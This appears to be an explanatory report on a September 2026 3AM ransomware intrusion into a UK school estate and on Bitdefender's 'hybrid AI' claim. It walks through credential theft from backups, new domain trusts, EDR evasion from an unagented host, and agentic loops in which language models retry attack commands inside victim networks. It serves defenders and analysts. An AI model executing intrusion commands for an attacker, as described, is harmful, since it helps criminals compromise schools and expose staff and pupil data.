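# The "hybrid AI" ransomware warning after the 3AM attack on UK schools

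## What was the warning, and who are 3AM?

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for restoring them. The criminals often steal a copy of the files first. On 3 November 2026 the security company Bitdefender published *3AM Hits European Schools*, Marius Baciu's investigation of a ransomware attack on a group of UK schools with connected networks. Baciu attributed the break-in to an affiliate of 3AM, a criminal business that supplies ransomware to other criminals. Parts of the intrusion looked to Baciu like the work of a person at a keyboard, and other parts like a language model that read the result of each command and tried again with a different one. Baciu called the mixture a hybrid.

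The word "warning" came from a trade press headline the next morning, *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* (Woollacott, 2026). Behind it is a Bitdefender forecast, quoted in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026), that hybrid attacks will become more common in 2027 because it makes economic sense for an attacker to set the goals and leave the mechanical work to a model. "Capabilities" is a slightly odd word for what Baciu described. Apart from the encryptor, the program that scrambles the files, the intruder used tools that ship with Windows and a handful of public ones, and Baciu stressed that none of them was new. If the forecast is right, schools can expect more attacks of a familiar kind, probably with less human labour in each.

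According to Coker, the attacker reached 50 computers and encrypted 37 of them. *3AM Ransomware Hits 37 UK School Systems in Suspected AI-Assisted Attack* (Ahmed, 2026), published on the day of the disclosure, can be misread as saying that 37 schools were hit, and the text attached to the article's picture leaves out the word "systems". A German account, *Kriminelle Mensch-Maschine-Teamarbeit bei Ransomware-Attacke auf Schule in Großbritannien* (Ladner, 2026), gives roughly the same figure of 37 but puts the number of affected systems at about 47.

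Bitdefender investigated one intrusion into one estate, over ten days in September, and did not report a wave of attacks. More than one school was involved because the intruder moved from one school's network into the next. Woollacott's word "campaign" and the plural in Bitdefender's own title can give the impression of separate attacks.

Nobody recovered an AI model. Bitdefender could not access the machine the attacker worked from, so Baciu cannot say which model it was, where it ran, or even whether a person was pasting text between the model and the school's network. The evidence for AI is behavioural, mainly the timing and style of the commands. Ladner nevertheless wrote that the attack proves AI agents are joining organised ransomware crime. *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack* (Ofonagoro, 2026) stayed closer to the evidence, describing "signs of possible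 AI use". Baciu claimed only that the attack was the first of its kind Bitdefender had investigated, and *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) had covered another possible first in July.

### How a ransomware attack proceeds

Attackers most often get in through exploited software flaws or stolen credentials, according to the security company Sophos in its talk *Inside 3AM Ransomware Tactics and How to Defend Against Real-World Attacks*. Much of this first step is automated. SiliconANGLE (2025) described attackers who use tools to find and break into unpatched devices, then switch to manual work that can last weeks or months. The hybrid claim concerns this manual stage, where Baciu thinks a model took over some of the typing.

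Once inside, the intruder steals passwords, especially an administrator's. With an administrator's password, the intruder can move between machines, find the files worth taking and copy them out of the network (exfiltration). The intruder runs the encryptor last, and many victims don't notice the attack until then, after their data has been stolen.

Symantec's *3AM*, the first public description of 3AM's encryptor, covers this last stage in detail. The program tries to stop backup and security services, encrypts the files that match its criteria and deletes the originals. It leaves a ransom note called RECOVER-FILES.txt in each folder it scans, then tries to delete the shadow copies, which are Windows snapshots that an administrator could use to restore the files. The attackers open the note by calling 3 a.m. "the time of mysticism", then threaten to sell the stolen data unless the victim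 makes a deal with them. The French security company Intrinsec adds in *3am in the ransoming* that 3AM publishes the data of victims who refuse to pay on a dedicated leak site, so a school that can restore all its files from backups could still have its data exposed.

3AM operates as ransomware-as-a-service. One group supplies the encryptor, and affiliates do the breaking in and hand over a share of what the victim pays. A 32-character key connects the pieces. The affiliate types it when launching the encryptor, the program copies it into the ransom note, and the victim presents it at an online portal where the negotiation takes place. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* classes 3AM as human-operated ransomware for this reason: somebody has to set the parameters for each victim. (A language model could presumably type them too. WatchGuard's label predates that worry.)

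Affiliates switch between ransomware services. In the attack that Symantec described, the intruder first tried LockBit, ransomware from a rival service, and turned to 3AM only after security software blocked it. The affiliate got 3AM onto three machines, but the defences blocked it on two of them. *FIN12* (2023), a report by France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, describes a group that switched more often. Between 2020 and 2023 it reportedly used Ryuk, then Conti, then joined the Hive, BlackCat and Nokoyawa services, and also used Play and Royal. The name 3AM therefore identifies whoever supplied the encryptor and is weak evidence about who broke into the schools. If the attacker used an AI model, that was this affiliate's choice, and it is unknown whether other 3AM affiliates work the same way.

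### A small school network

The rest of the case depends on a few features of Windows networks. To illustrate them, suppose a charity runs three schools, A, B and C, each of which managed its own computers before joining the charity.

School A keeps its staff accounts and computers in one directory, called an Active Directory domain. A teacher at A can log on to any classroom PC there, but not to the PCs at School B, which has its own domain. Each domain has administrators, whose accounts can control every machine in it. Someone who steals an administrator's password at A can control all of A's machines, but the password gives them no access at B.

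Now suppose the charity wants teachers to work at both sites. Its IT manager can set up a domain trust, a configured link that lets accounts from one domain log on in the other. Baciu explains that this is fiddly, because both sides need the right settings, each domain has to be able to find the other by name, and one wrong detail stops the link from working. A trust also doesn't make A's administrator an administrator at B, since somebody must grant those rights separately. But an intruder who holds administrators' passwords for both domains can set up the trust and grant the rights, and then use a single account everywhere. In September the intruder built such links between the estate's domains. Baciu points out that this leaves a trace, and that new trusts are easy to set an alert for because they are rare on a normal network.

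Most of the charity's computers run an endpoint agent, security software that records activity and can block an attack. If one old server at C does not, an intruder who reaches it can work there with little chance of anyone noticing. The intruder can also run 3AM's encryptor on that server to scramble files on a computer at A, because the encryptor has a network setting as well as a local one.

The intruder needs to bring few tools of their own. The technician at A already uses PowerShell, the Windows command language, to change settings on forty machines at once, and Windows Management Instrumentation (WMI) to run commands on a PC in another building. Using the same tools for an attack is called "living off the land". Defenders can't simply ban tools that technicians need, and an attacker's commands look much like a technician's. This method is the norm in serious attacks. Baciu cites Bitdefender's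 earlier study of about 700,000 security incidents, in which 84% of the high-severity attacks involved built-in tools of this sort.

### Where 3AM came from

Coker and SOCRadar's *threeam Ransomware Group* both date the first observation of the 3AM encryptor to February 2023. According to WatchGuard, the news site BleepingComputer had known about the program since then but was waiting for enough detail to publish. Symantec published the first description on 13 September 2023, the same day as SiliconANGLE's *New '3AM' ransomware strain used in place of failed LockBit attack* (2023). Symantec's researchers had found a program written in Rust that appeared to belong to a completely new ransomware family, and they had seen it in only one attack.

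They could not say whether its makers had ties to any known gang, though some of the encryptor's command options reminded them of Conti, a large ransomware group that has since disbanded. Intrinsec went further in its report *ThreeAM ransomware*, judging it likely that 3AM operates under a reorganised Conti, specifically the team that became the Royal ransomware group. SC Magazine's *Newly emergent 3AM ransomware operations ties examined* lists some of the overlap behind this judgement, including a PowerShell script that installed the intrusion tool Cobalt Strike, and a security certificate from a machine linked to Royal's attacks in 2022. Such overlap could reflect common ownership, or former colleagues who kept using the same suppliers and methods.

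Later accounts make the link sound firmer than this. Sophos, in *A familiar playbook with a twist*, describes 3AM as a rebranding of Royal and its successor BlackSuit, but credits that judgement to Intrinsec and other organisations. Red Piranha's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) treats the analysis of the Sophos case as independent confirmation, although it is mostly not independent. Sophos does have some evidence of its own. Leaked chat logs from another gang, Black Basta, mention 3AM, and a 3AM intruder in 2025 gave a scheduled task a name that also appears in a Conti manual leaked in 2021. A connection to former Conti people seems likely, but its exact form is unknown.

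Intrinsec also found 3AM experimenting with publicity. Someone, probably using a bot, was replying on X to followers of a victim's official account to tell them about the theft.

### The fake help desk

Sophos reconstructed, almost day by day, an earlier 3AM intrusion at an unnamed organisation in the first quarter of 2025. The attackers had collected staff email addresses and the IT department's phone number. They signed one employee up to many mailing lists, so that 24 unwanted emails arrived within three minutes, and rang the employee while the emails were still coming in. The caller ID showed the IT department's number. Because the employee did have an email problem, the call was believable, and the employee let the caller take over the computer through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help tool. Flooding an inbox like this is called email bombing, and the phone call is called vishing,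 short for voice phishing.

The attackers used that session to start a virtual machine, a second computer running in software, inside the employee's PC. It ran Windows 7 and contained a backdoor, and the endpoint agent on the real PC could not monitor activity inside it. Five hours after the first compromise, the attackers were running PowerShell on one of the organisation's servers. They took over a domain administrator's account, though Sophos could not establish how, and used it to reach nine other machines. On the third day they uploaded about 868 gigabytes of data to a cloud storage company.

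The attackers had trouble encrypting the network. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, kept blocking their remote desktop sessions, and they tried three times to uninstall it without success. On the ninth day they found the one server without an endpoint agent and launched the encryptor from there against 88 computers. The agents on the other machines detected and stopped the remote encryption, so most of the damage was limited to that server.

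The school attack resembles this one in its second half. According to Coker, the intruder there also reached the other machines from an unmanaged host. Bitdefender could not determine how the intruder first got into the schools, so we can't assume that the attack began with a fake phone call. That trick isn't unique to 3AM. Microsoft first reported it in May 2024 in connection with a different group, and Sophos had found more than 55 attempts to use it.

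### Activity in 2025 and 2026

3AM is a fairly small operation. On 23 November 2026, ransomware.live's *Threeam/3am*, which tracks the group's claims, listed 100 victims in 22 countries since 2023, which put 3AM 75th among 392 groups. Such counts are rough because victims who pay quickly may never be named on a leak site. SOCRadar lists only 55 victims for 3AM.

The group posts its victims in batches, with long gaps in between. The June 2026 version of ransomware.live's tracker page, *Threeam / 3am*, shows fifteen listings in 2025, the last nine of them on 25 May. It shows no more for eleven months, then nine on 1 May 2026 and twelve on 12 June. Red Piranha counted the same twelve, spread over nine countries. The tracker dates the attack on one of the victims posted in May 2026 to the previous November, so the gap in listings does not mean the attacks stopped. By late November 2026 the tracker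 had listed another fifteen victims, the latest dated 9 October.

Ransomware.live estimates that 3AM takes an average of 86 days to publicly claim an attack. If the group encrypted an organisation on 19 September, the last day of the school intrusion, it would on that average claim the attack in mid-December.

Three of the hundred victims on the list are in education, compared with twenty each in manufacturing and professional services and eighteen in healthcare. The June version includes a Catholic school, which 3AM listed in September 2024, and a Vermont school district from January 2025. A separate WatchGuard table, which gives sectors and countries but no names, includes one education victim in the United Kingdom, possibly one of the same three. With so few education victims, it is hard to argue that 3AM's affiliates seek out schools.

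## What happened on the school network in September 2026?

The recorded part of the intrusion began on Thursday 10 September 2026 and ended on Saturday 19 September. The attacker started with passwords stored in a backup system, copied 40 finance-related files, and finished with an administrator's account that worked in three domains. Coker, who summarised Baciu's investigation, gives dates for most of the stages.

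### The way in

The attacker's point of entry and the date of the break-in are unknown. On 10 September the attacker was already reading passwords from the estate's backup system, which an outsider normally can't do without first getting a foothold on the network. The break-in therefore happened that day or earlier, possibly much earlier.

In the 2025 case, Sophos found that the fake help-desk caller had opened a new tab in the employee's Chrome session and gone to a recently created web address that imitated Microsoft's Quick Assist. No comparable detail has emerged about how the attackers got into the schools' network.

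A school that doesn't know how an intruder got in can reset every password and rebuild every server, and still leave the original opening in place. That opening could be an unpatched device or an account with a reused password.

### 10 September: passwords from the backup system

A backup program usually runs at night, when nobody is there to type a password. It has to log in to the servers it copies, so it stores their passwords in a form it can read back. Windows has a built-in feature for encrypting such passwords, the Data Protection API, which ties the encryption to a particular user account or computer. This protects the passwords from a thief who copies the file to another computer. It protects them much less from someone who already controls the original computer, because that person can use the same feature to decrypt them.

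According to Coker, the attacker decrypted the stored credentials this way. The backup software was apparently Veeam, a widely used business product. Baciu describes a call to Veeam's web interface and lists a published Veeam script among the attacker's tools.

Backup accounts usually have broad access because they need to read nearly everything. A backup system shared by several schools may also hold administrators' passwords for more than one domain. After the attack, Bitdefender advised never keeping privileged credentials for several domains in one place. That suggests the attacker found such credentials together, though Coker does not say so.

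The theft also gave the attacker a possible route to the backups nine days before the encryption. Victims with good backups have less reason to pay, so ransomware crews benefit from finding the backups early.

### 12 and 13 September: commands from a database server

Over the weekend the attacker tested connections to other computers from a machine that ran SQL Server, Microsoft's database software. Windows can record which program started which, and here the database software had launched the attacker's commands (it was their "parent process"). This is unusual, because a database normally just answers queries from other programs, such as a finance system. When a database launches Windows commands, somebody may have used high privileges in the database to make it do so, or exploited a flaw in an application connected to it.

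The database may have been the way in, but the activity on the backup system came two days earlier. Coker doesn't say what the database was for. Veeam can keep its settings in a SQL Server database, so the database server and the backup server might be the same machine.

The attacker used stolen administrator credentials to send a series of commands from this machine to the WMI service on a target computer. A person or a model chose each new command based on the previous result. The timing of these commands is a large part of Bitdefender's case that a model took part. Some attempts failed, and the attacker switched from PowerShell to wmic, an older tool for sending commands to WMI.

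Testing of this kind shows an intruder which machines accept a stolen password. On those machines, the intruder can run commands remotely without sending the user a malicious attachment. Because the login uses a correct administrator's password and comes from another machine on the school's own network, it can easily pass for a technician's work, even at a weekend.

### 14 September: two new administrators

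On the Monday, the attacker began to establish persistence, which means making sure an intruder can return after defenders have found and closed one way in.

Coker reports that the attacker ran Mimikatz, a well-known public tool that extracts passwords and similar secrets from Windows. It works because Windows keeps some credentials in memory while people are logged on, so that they don't have to type a password each time they open a shared folder. If an administrator has logged on to a machine to fix something, someone with enough control of that machine may be able to extract the administrator's credentials too. Coker also reports that the attacker created two backdoor domain-administrator accounts by separate routes, but does not describe those routes.

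Creating new accounts can help an attacker who already has working stolen ones keep access. A stolen password is useless once its owner changes it, and the owner may notice strange activity first. An account that the attacker created has no real owner to notice anything. Creating two also meant that a technician who found and deleted one might reasonably think the job was done.

Ladner mentions only one backdoor account, which the attacker used to move between domains. Coker also mentions only one when describing the later spread across the estate. The second account may have been a spare.

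A domain administrator's account has no administrative rights in other domains, which is why the trusts mattered later. Encryption was still five days away, and Coker reports only the theft of the finance files between this Monday and the following Saturday. The attacker may have been reading files or waiting for the weekend, or may have been an affiliate busy with other victims.

### The finance files and the registry

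At some point after creating the accounts, the attacker gathered 40 finance-related files with robocopy, a Windows tool for copying folders in bulk. The attacker then sent the files to a command-and-control server, an internet computer that an intruder uses to direct an attack and can use to receive stolen data. The transfer used HTTP POST, the type of web request a browser makes when someone submits an online form, which a school's network carries many times a day.

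The theft of forty files was small compared with the Sophos case, in which the 3AM intruders uploaded about 868 gigabytes. A few well-chosen files can still do damage, because finance folders may contain payroll records, bank details or an insurance policy that shows how much the victim could claim after an attack. Coker does not say what the forty files contained, but they were probably useful to the attacker as a threat.

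The figure is also best read as a minimum. *Data Exfiltration and Threat Actor Infrastructure Exposed*, from the security company Huntress, explains that investigators can miss the gathering of stolen files if only some machines have an endpoint agent, or if the intruder's method starts no new program for the agent to record. Huntress has seen intruders send data out with ordinary backup programs, and even with finger, an obscure Windows utility. At least one machine on the school network had no agent, so the attacker could have taken other files from it without leaving much trace.

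Coker's account of the theft cites Bitdefender as saying that the attacker used the Windows registry to transfer data. The registry is a database of settings for Windows and installed programs, such as which programs start at log-in. Administrators can read and change it on another computer over the network. An intruder with the same rights can leave data in a registry entry and collect it with a later command.

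This can help the intruder avoid detection. The data never has to be saved as an ordinary file on the disk, so a search for suspicious files could miss it, and a connection that reads registry settings looks like routine administration. But Bitdefender called the method "an unusual choice and a strong indicator to hunt for". Most registry entries hold short settings, so a large block of unexplained data stands out to anyone who checks.

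It is unclear what the attacker sent this way. Coker's article makes the remark right after describing the theft, which suggests that the finance files passed through the registry before leaving the network. The method would also suit the results of remote commands, which are usually much shorter than such files.

### 19 September: three domains in three hours

On the second Saturday, the attacker joined three Active Directory domains with two-way trusts and extended the backdoor account's access across the network. Coker estimates that this took about three hours. A two-way trust lets accounts from either domain log on in the other, whereas a one-way trust allows this in only one direction.

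Ofonagoro also counts three compromised networks. None of the accounts gives the number of schools. Baciu writes that the affiliate breached the estate and then used the trusts to reach "other schools", and the plural implies at least three schools in total. That is consistent with one domain per school, but an estate can also run several schools on one domain.

The trusts apparently did not work smoothly at first. After building them, the attacker ran diagnostic checks and restarted the Windows service that maintains the secure connection between domains. Bitdefender considers this stage the clearest example of work split between a person and a model.

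An intruder with administrators' passwords for all three domains could have attacked each one separately, without creating trusts between them. Joining the domains let one account work in all of them, so the attacker could prepare the encryption from one place. New trusts are easy to notice, which may be why the attacker left this step until the last day.

Earlier 3AM intruders had looked for links between domains. The security company Blackpoint Cyber's *Threat Profile* (2025) includes nltest, a Windows utility that can list a network's existing trusts, among the group's known tools. Listing trusts is a much smaller step than creating them. An intruder can use an existing trust to reach another network, but on this estate the attacker had to create one.

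Coker reports activity on all three weekend days between 10 and 19 September. This may have helped the attacker, because few people are in a school office at weekends to notice files that won't open. The timing could also be a coincidence, since ten days is a short period and Coker doesn't give the attacker's working hours.

### The machine without an endpoint agent

The attacker reached 50 machines from what Coker calls an unmanaged host, a computer on the network without the estate's endpoint agent. Coker doesn't say what kind of computer it was. On a school network, it might be an old, forgotten server or a PC that a department bought for itself.

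With no agent on that machine, the attacker could run a password-stealing tool there without setting off an alarm. Agents on other computers can still detect commands arriving over the network, but each detects only the activity on its own computer. The agent on an office PC detects an administrator connecting from another school computer and running a Windows utility. That is suspicious only if the agent, or a person reading its alerts, has information that casts doubt on the administrator.

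One unprotected machine can therefore weaken the protection on all the others. The intruder can also return to it, because when an agent on another machine blocks a command, the intruder remains on the machine that sent it.

Baciu could not examine "the machine the attacker worked from", which could mean the unmanaged host or the attacker's own computer. If it was the unmanaged host, the missing agent that helped the attacker also left investigators without some of the best evidence about the AI model.

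### The encryption

Before encrypting anything, the attacker tried to remove the endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools. Coker and Ladner both describe these attempts, but neither says how many machines the tools were removed from.

The attacker then encrypted 37 of the 50 machines. (Coker writes "decrypting", which must be a slip.) Ladner dates the encryption to Saturday 19 September, the same day as the new trusts. Everything after the three-hour job therefore happened within at most 21 hours, and a defender who saw the first trust appear would have had less than a day to react.

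Thirteen machines escaped encryption. Their security agents may have blocked the encryptor, as the agents did in the Sophos case, but the published accounts don't confirm this. The machines might also have been switched off, or the attacker might have left them alone. The attacker encrypted about three-quarters of the machines reached, a far better result than the 3AM crew managed in 2025. The attempts to remove the security software may be part of the reason.

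Ladner adds that the attacker deleted system-state backups, which are copies of the settings Windows needs to run. On a server that manages a domain, they include the directory of accounts and computers. Losing them can make rebuilding the network much slower, because technicians may have to recreate the directory before anyone can log on normally, but it doesn't mean losing pupils' coursework or the school's financial accounts. It is unknown whether the estate's ordinary file backups survived. It would be unsafe to assume they did, because the attacker had held passwords from the backup system since the first day.

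### The tools

The attacker's toolkit was mostly software that schools already have. This list follows Baciu, with robocopy added from Coker.

| Tool | Ordinary use | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| PowerShell | Giving Windows commands and automating routine jobs | Included in Windows |
| WMI and wmic | Checking and controlling other computers | Included in Windows |
| reg | Reading and changing the registry | Included in Windows |
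| netsh | Changing network and firewall settings | Included in Windows |
| rundll32 | Running code stored in Windows library files | Included in Windows |
| robocopy | Copying folders in bulk | Included in Windows |
| Domain and scheduling utilities | Managing domains and running programs at set times | Included in Windows |
| Impacket-style tool | Running commands remotely, often in security testing | Public |
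| Mimikatz | Testing how well Windows protects passwords | Public |
| Veeam script | Working with the Veeam backup product | Public |
| 3AM encryptor | None | Supplied by 3AM |

Four of these, netsh, PowerShell, reg and rundll32, were among the five most abused programs in Bitdefender's earlier study of security incidents. A technician reviewing the network's logs would have recognised most of the program names and had to judge from the time, account and sequence of commands whether a colleague had run them.

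### What happened to the schools

The public accounts of the attack describe the commands in detail but include little about the consequences. They do not name the estate, give the size of any ransom demand, or report whether anyone paid, whether the schools cancelled lessons, or how long the recovery took. There probably was a demand, because the 3AM encryptor normally leaves a note inviting the victim to negotiate.

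Even the figure of 37 machines is little help in judging the disruption. If they were classroom PCs, technicians could have wiped them and reinstalled Windows while teachers managed without them for a few days, but if they included the servers that hold registers, timetables and staff files, losing a handful could have stopped much of the schools' administrative work. The attack ended on a Saturday, so staff had at most the rest of the weekend to recover before a normal Monday morning.

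The Department for Education (DfE), which is responsible for schools in England, has published fuller accounts of other attacks. *Fylde Coast Academy* describes one in September 2024, in which ransomware encrypted everything on the trust's own premises, including the backup storage attached to its network. The criminals took around two million files, totalling two terabytes, which included names, addresses, national insurance numbers and possibly bank details. Staff learned of the attack when people had trouble using the network and the internet, and the broadband supplier later found a large spike in traffic from the previous weekend. A theft of 40 documents would be much harder to spot from network traffic.

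The DfE's *Active Learning Trust* shows how the date of an attack can affect the recovery. The trust's technicians and outside experts worked for weeks over the summer. They began with the secondary schools, because students needed printed A-level results to confirm university places, and finished that part the day before the results came out. The other schools were ready by the end of the holiday. 3AM attacked the school network in September, so its recovery could not use the summer break in the same way.

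Nobody has reported whether the attacker took pupils' data. The only confirmed theft is of finance-related files, and the published reports don't describe their contents. Such files can contain personal information, such as staff salaries or the names of parents who owe money for school meals. The attacker also had administrator access to the estate's domains, so could probably have opened many other records. The estate's logs may show whether that happened, if the relevant machines kept any.

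## What does "hybrid AI" mean?

Bitdefender normally sorts attacks that involve AI into three categories. In an AI-generated attack, a language model writes the malware itself, often in bulk. In an AI-assisted attack, human engineers build the malware and use a model to work faster. In an AI-operated attack, a model carries out the intrusion by writing commands, reading the results and adjusting. The school attack was labelled "hybrid" because Baciu could not fit it into any one of these categories.

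The term "hybrid AI" is unrelated to hybrid warfare, in which a state combines military force with cyberattacks, sabotage or propaganda. It also doesn't mean that 3AM's encryptor contains AI. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes a program that did contain AI. PromptLock used a language model to interpret the victim's files and write a customised ransom note, but it turned out to be a demonstration for an academic paper.

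### Making the tools and running the attack

Bitdefender's example of AI-generated malware comes from APT36, a Pakistan-based hacking group that mainly targets the Indian government. *APT36*, published by Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues in March 2026, found that the group was producing about one new malware variant a day, often in little-used programming languages that make malware harder for security software to recognise. The researchers called the output "vibeware", and much of it was poor. One program could steal passwords saved in a browser but could not send them anywhere, because its developers had left a placeholder where the receiving address should have been. The researchers also found traces of AI code editors in the group's projects. The attackers still did the hacking manually, and one of their commands contained a typing error.

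The AI-assisted example is SilkParasite, an espionage operation against government bodies across Central Asia. *SilkParasite* (Zugec, 2026) summarises Bitdefender's investigation of the operation's seven families of remote access tools, which let an intruder control a computer from afar. Most of the code was expert work, but one tool still contained test functions that developers normally remove before release, and another had an encryption key set to "change_this_key". Bitdefender had only medium confidence that a model had helped, and the clearest sign of AI was a phishing document rather than anything in the code.

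APT36's and SilkParasite's malware both contained forgotten placeholders, so the distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted depends largely on how good the rest of the code is. Zugec treats it as a matter of degree, calling APT36's malware "primarily generated" and SilkParasite's "primarily assisted".

Both of those categories describe how people made the malware, while "AI-operated" describes who runs the attack, so one attack could be both AI-generated and AI-operated. APT36 used AI-written malware and human hackers. The 3AM affiliate used familiar tools, and it is unclear who was choosing and writing the commands. Baciu's hybrid is therefore a mixture of an AI-operated attack and an ordinary human one. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reported that attackers who had used AI for development and planning began using it in live operations that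 spring.

The press coverage blurred these terms. Ofonagoro and Ahmed both have "AI-assisted" in their headlines, which in Bitdefender's scheme would put the school attack in the same category as SilkParasite. Woollacott has "AI-automated" in a subheading. "AI-assisted" is a fair description in everyday English, and Bitdefender's own usage isn't strict either. Schipor and colleagues wrote of "AI-assisted malware industrialization" at APT36. They also called that group's approach "hybrid", meaning that the group kept using its older, reliable tools alongside the new ones.

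### How an agentic loop works

A language model only produces text. To change anything on a computer it needs a program around it that runs the commands it writes and returns the results. That program and the model together form an agentic loop. Suppose a school technician wants an office computer to print on the library printer:

1. The technician gives the program a goal, which is to add the printer and print a test page.
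2. The program passes the goal to the model. The model writes a command to add the printer, and the program runs it.
3. Windows returns an error, because the printer's driver (the software Windows needs to control it) is missing.
4. The program sends the error to the model. The model writes a command to install the driver, then repeats the original command.
5. The test page prints and the program stops. It would also have stopped after, say, ten failed attempts and asked the technician for help.

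An ordinary script can retry too, but only in ways its author planned. If the author didn't plan for a missing driver, the script will keep failing at the same point. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) makes the same distinction between agentic AI and older attack automation. Its example is JADEPUFFER, a ransomware agent that recovered from a failed login in 31 seconds.

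Until recently, AI models were weak at recovering from errors. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still listed "failing to recover from simple errors without human intervention" among the reasons autonomous attacks remained limited. Baciu thinks a model did recover from errors on the school network.

### The division of labour

In the printer example, the technician decides which printer to add and the loop deals with the missing driver. Baciu inferred a similar split in the school attack, mainly from the timing of the commands, with a person choosing each new task and a model retrying failed commands. When the attacker joined the estate's domains, for instance, a person would have decided to join them, and the model would have worked through the settings, read the errors and tried again. Baciu presents the idea that a model did this configuration work as "interpretation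 and not a finding".

Other attackers have divided the work differently. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025. The paper summarises the division of labour as "human intent, AI execution", a phrase that also fits the school attack. But in the espionage campaign, Claude also decided what to probe next inside the victims' networks, while people set the overall direction and returned for the final download of stolen data. On Baciu's reading, the 3AM affiliate stepped in after every task.

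### Three arrangements with one name

Because nobody recovered a model, at least three arrangements remain possible. The attacker might have used an unattended loop, which runs every command until the task succeeds or the program quits. The loop might instead have shown each command to a person and waited for approval. Or a person might have pasted error messages into a chatbot and copied its answers back, without any loop program. Baciu allows for this last arrangement, although it isn't an agentic loop by Baciu's own definition, which requires a program that runs what the model writes.

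Weak evidence suggests that approval is the least likely of these. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) compared 47 AI systems for attack with 35 for defence. The attack systems largely worked without human approval, while most of the defensive ones kept a person in control. The survey covers published systems, and a criminal's set-up could be quite different.

The arrangement matters most for speed. An unattended loop runs as fast as the model and the network allow, even when the attacker is away. According to Trend Micro, JADEPUFFER's agent issued more than 600 distinct payloads in a short period. If a person has to approve the agent's actions, the attack can go only as fast as that person reads. Copying text by hand from a chatbot window is slower still, and makes it hard to work on several school networks at once, as an affiliate with several unattended loops could. The retries on the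 school network came 40 to 101 seconds apart, which is slow enough that any of the three arrangements seems possible.

Skill is less straightforward. ZeroFox argues that a shortage of people able to carry out a whole intrusion has probably been the main limit on the supply of ransomware attacks for years, and that an AI agent can now fill the gap. An unattended loop would do most to fill it. A person who copies commands from a chatbot needs some idea of when the answer is wrong, and approval adds little if the person approving can't follow the commands. (Someone who approves everything has an unattended loop with extra clicking.)

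Attackers used to need separate skills to build a reliable loop, but they can now start from existing software. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns of "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers who use ARTEX and similar frameworks. These frameworks apply AI agents to penetration testing, the practice of breaking into a network to find its weaknesses.

Guru and colleagues give a reason not to overstate the importance of the arrangement. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each for risk. About 80% had used Claude Code, an agentic coding tool that can run commands, but their risk profiles were statistically indistinguishable from those of accounts that had used only the ordinary chat interface. The riskiest accounts differed from the rest in asking for hands-on help inside a victim's network, such as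 moving between machines. Only 54 of the 832 had done that. The study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so the proportions may differ among attackers in general.

A command leaves much the same record on a school's computers whether a person pasted it or a program sent it. But a person pauses, gets distracted and makes typing errors, while a program running unattended should keep a steadier pace. If the attacker used a commercial model, the company behind it may also have a record of the whole conversation, which is how Anthropic could study the accounts it banned. No company would have that record if the model ran on the attacker's own computer.

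It also matters where the program that contacts the model runs. If it runs on the victim's machine, the victim's network may record connections to an AI service. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* gives the example of LameHug, malware that requested commands from an online model while it ran. The commands varied from victim to victim, so the connections to AI services were one of the few dependable ways to detect it. If the program runs on the attacker's side, only the commands are visible on the victim's network.

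### Other ways to classify AI attacks

Bitdefender's categories compete with several others, and the school attack moves around depending on which scheme is applied.

Sophos places attacks on a "gradient of autonomy", which it explains with a driving analogy. In an AI-generated attack, the person drives and the AI is a passenger. In an AI-augmented attack, they share responsibility. In an AI-orchestrated attack, the AI drives and the person only sets the destination. Sophos counts an attack as orchestrated even if an agent runs only part of it, for example when a person breaks in and then hands over. The school attack could therefore count as orchestrated, but "AI-augmented" is also defensible because the AI went back to a person for a new goal at each stage. Sophos also uses "AI-generated" more broadly than Bitdefender, to cover any code, website or message that a model produces and a person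 then uses. APT36's and SilkParasite's malware would probably both count.

Recorded Future's five-level scale measures how far attackers have progressed in using AI. At Level 3, attackers have a model generate commands and adapt code during an attack. At Level 4, an AI framework plans several steps and uses tools, with a person still involved. Level 5 has no human oversight. The school attack would be Level 3 if the model only wrote and corrected commands, and Level 4 if it planned sequences of them. In cases up to late 2025, Recorded Future found no verified example of Level 5 and one contested example of Level 4, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed.

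*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes six levels, based on which jobs the AI performs. At Level 2 the AI makes the plan and people carry it out, and at higher levels it also takes over scanning, breaking in and finally fixing the weaknesses. A person who follows a chatbot's instructions fits Level 2 well. Baciu's hybrid doesn't fit any level, because the person apparently did the planning and left the execution to the AI, while the scale assumes that AI takes over the planning first. One could reply that the model did a little planning each time it chose a different command. The related *CAI Fluency* (2025) distinguishes AI that suggests options for a person to decide on from AI that acts alone under human oversight. That distinction would be more useful here if it were known which kind applied.

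Stage 5 on Google's scale covers attacks in which AI carries out several phases and at least one human operator is involved. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google now considers this stage reached. The announcement declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived" and followed Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which was published thirteen days after Baciu's investigation. A Stage 5 attack could look much like what Baciu calls a hybrid, so one company might describe an intrusion as "hybrid" while another describes the same intrusion as part of an autonomous era.

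Sysdig, the security company that reported on JADEPUFFER, uses the term "agentic threat actor" for an operator whose ability to attack comes from an AI agent "rather than a human-driven toolkit", as quoted in CX Today's *First Fully Autonomous AI Ransomware Campaign Raises the Stakes for Enterprise Cybersecurity*. The term describes the attacker rather than the attack, and it is hard to apply to the 3AM affiliate, who seems to have had both an AI agent and a human-driven toolkit.

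### Is a hybrid a distinct kind of attack?

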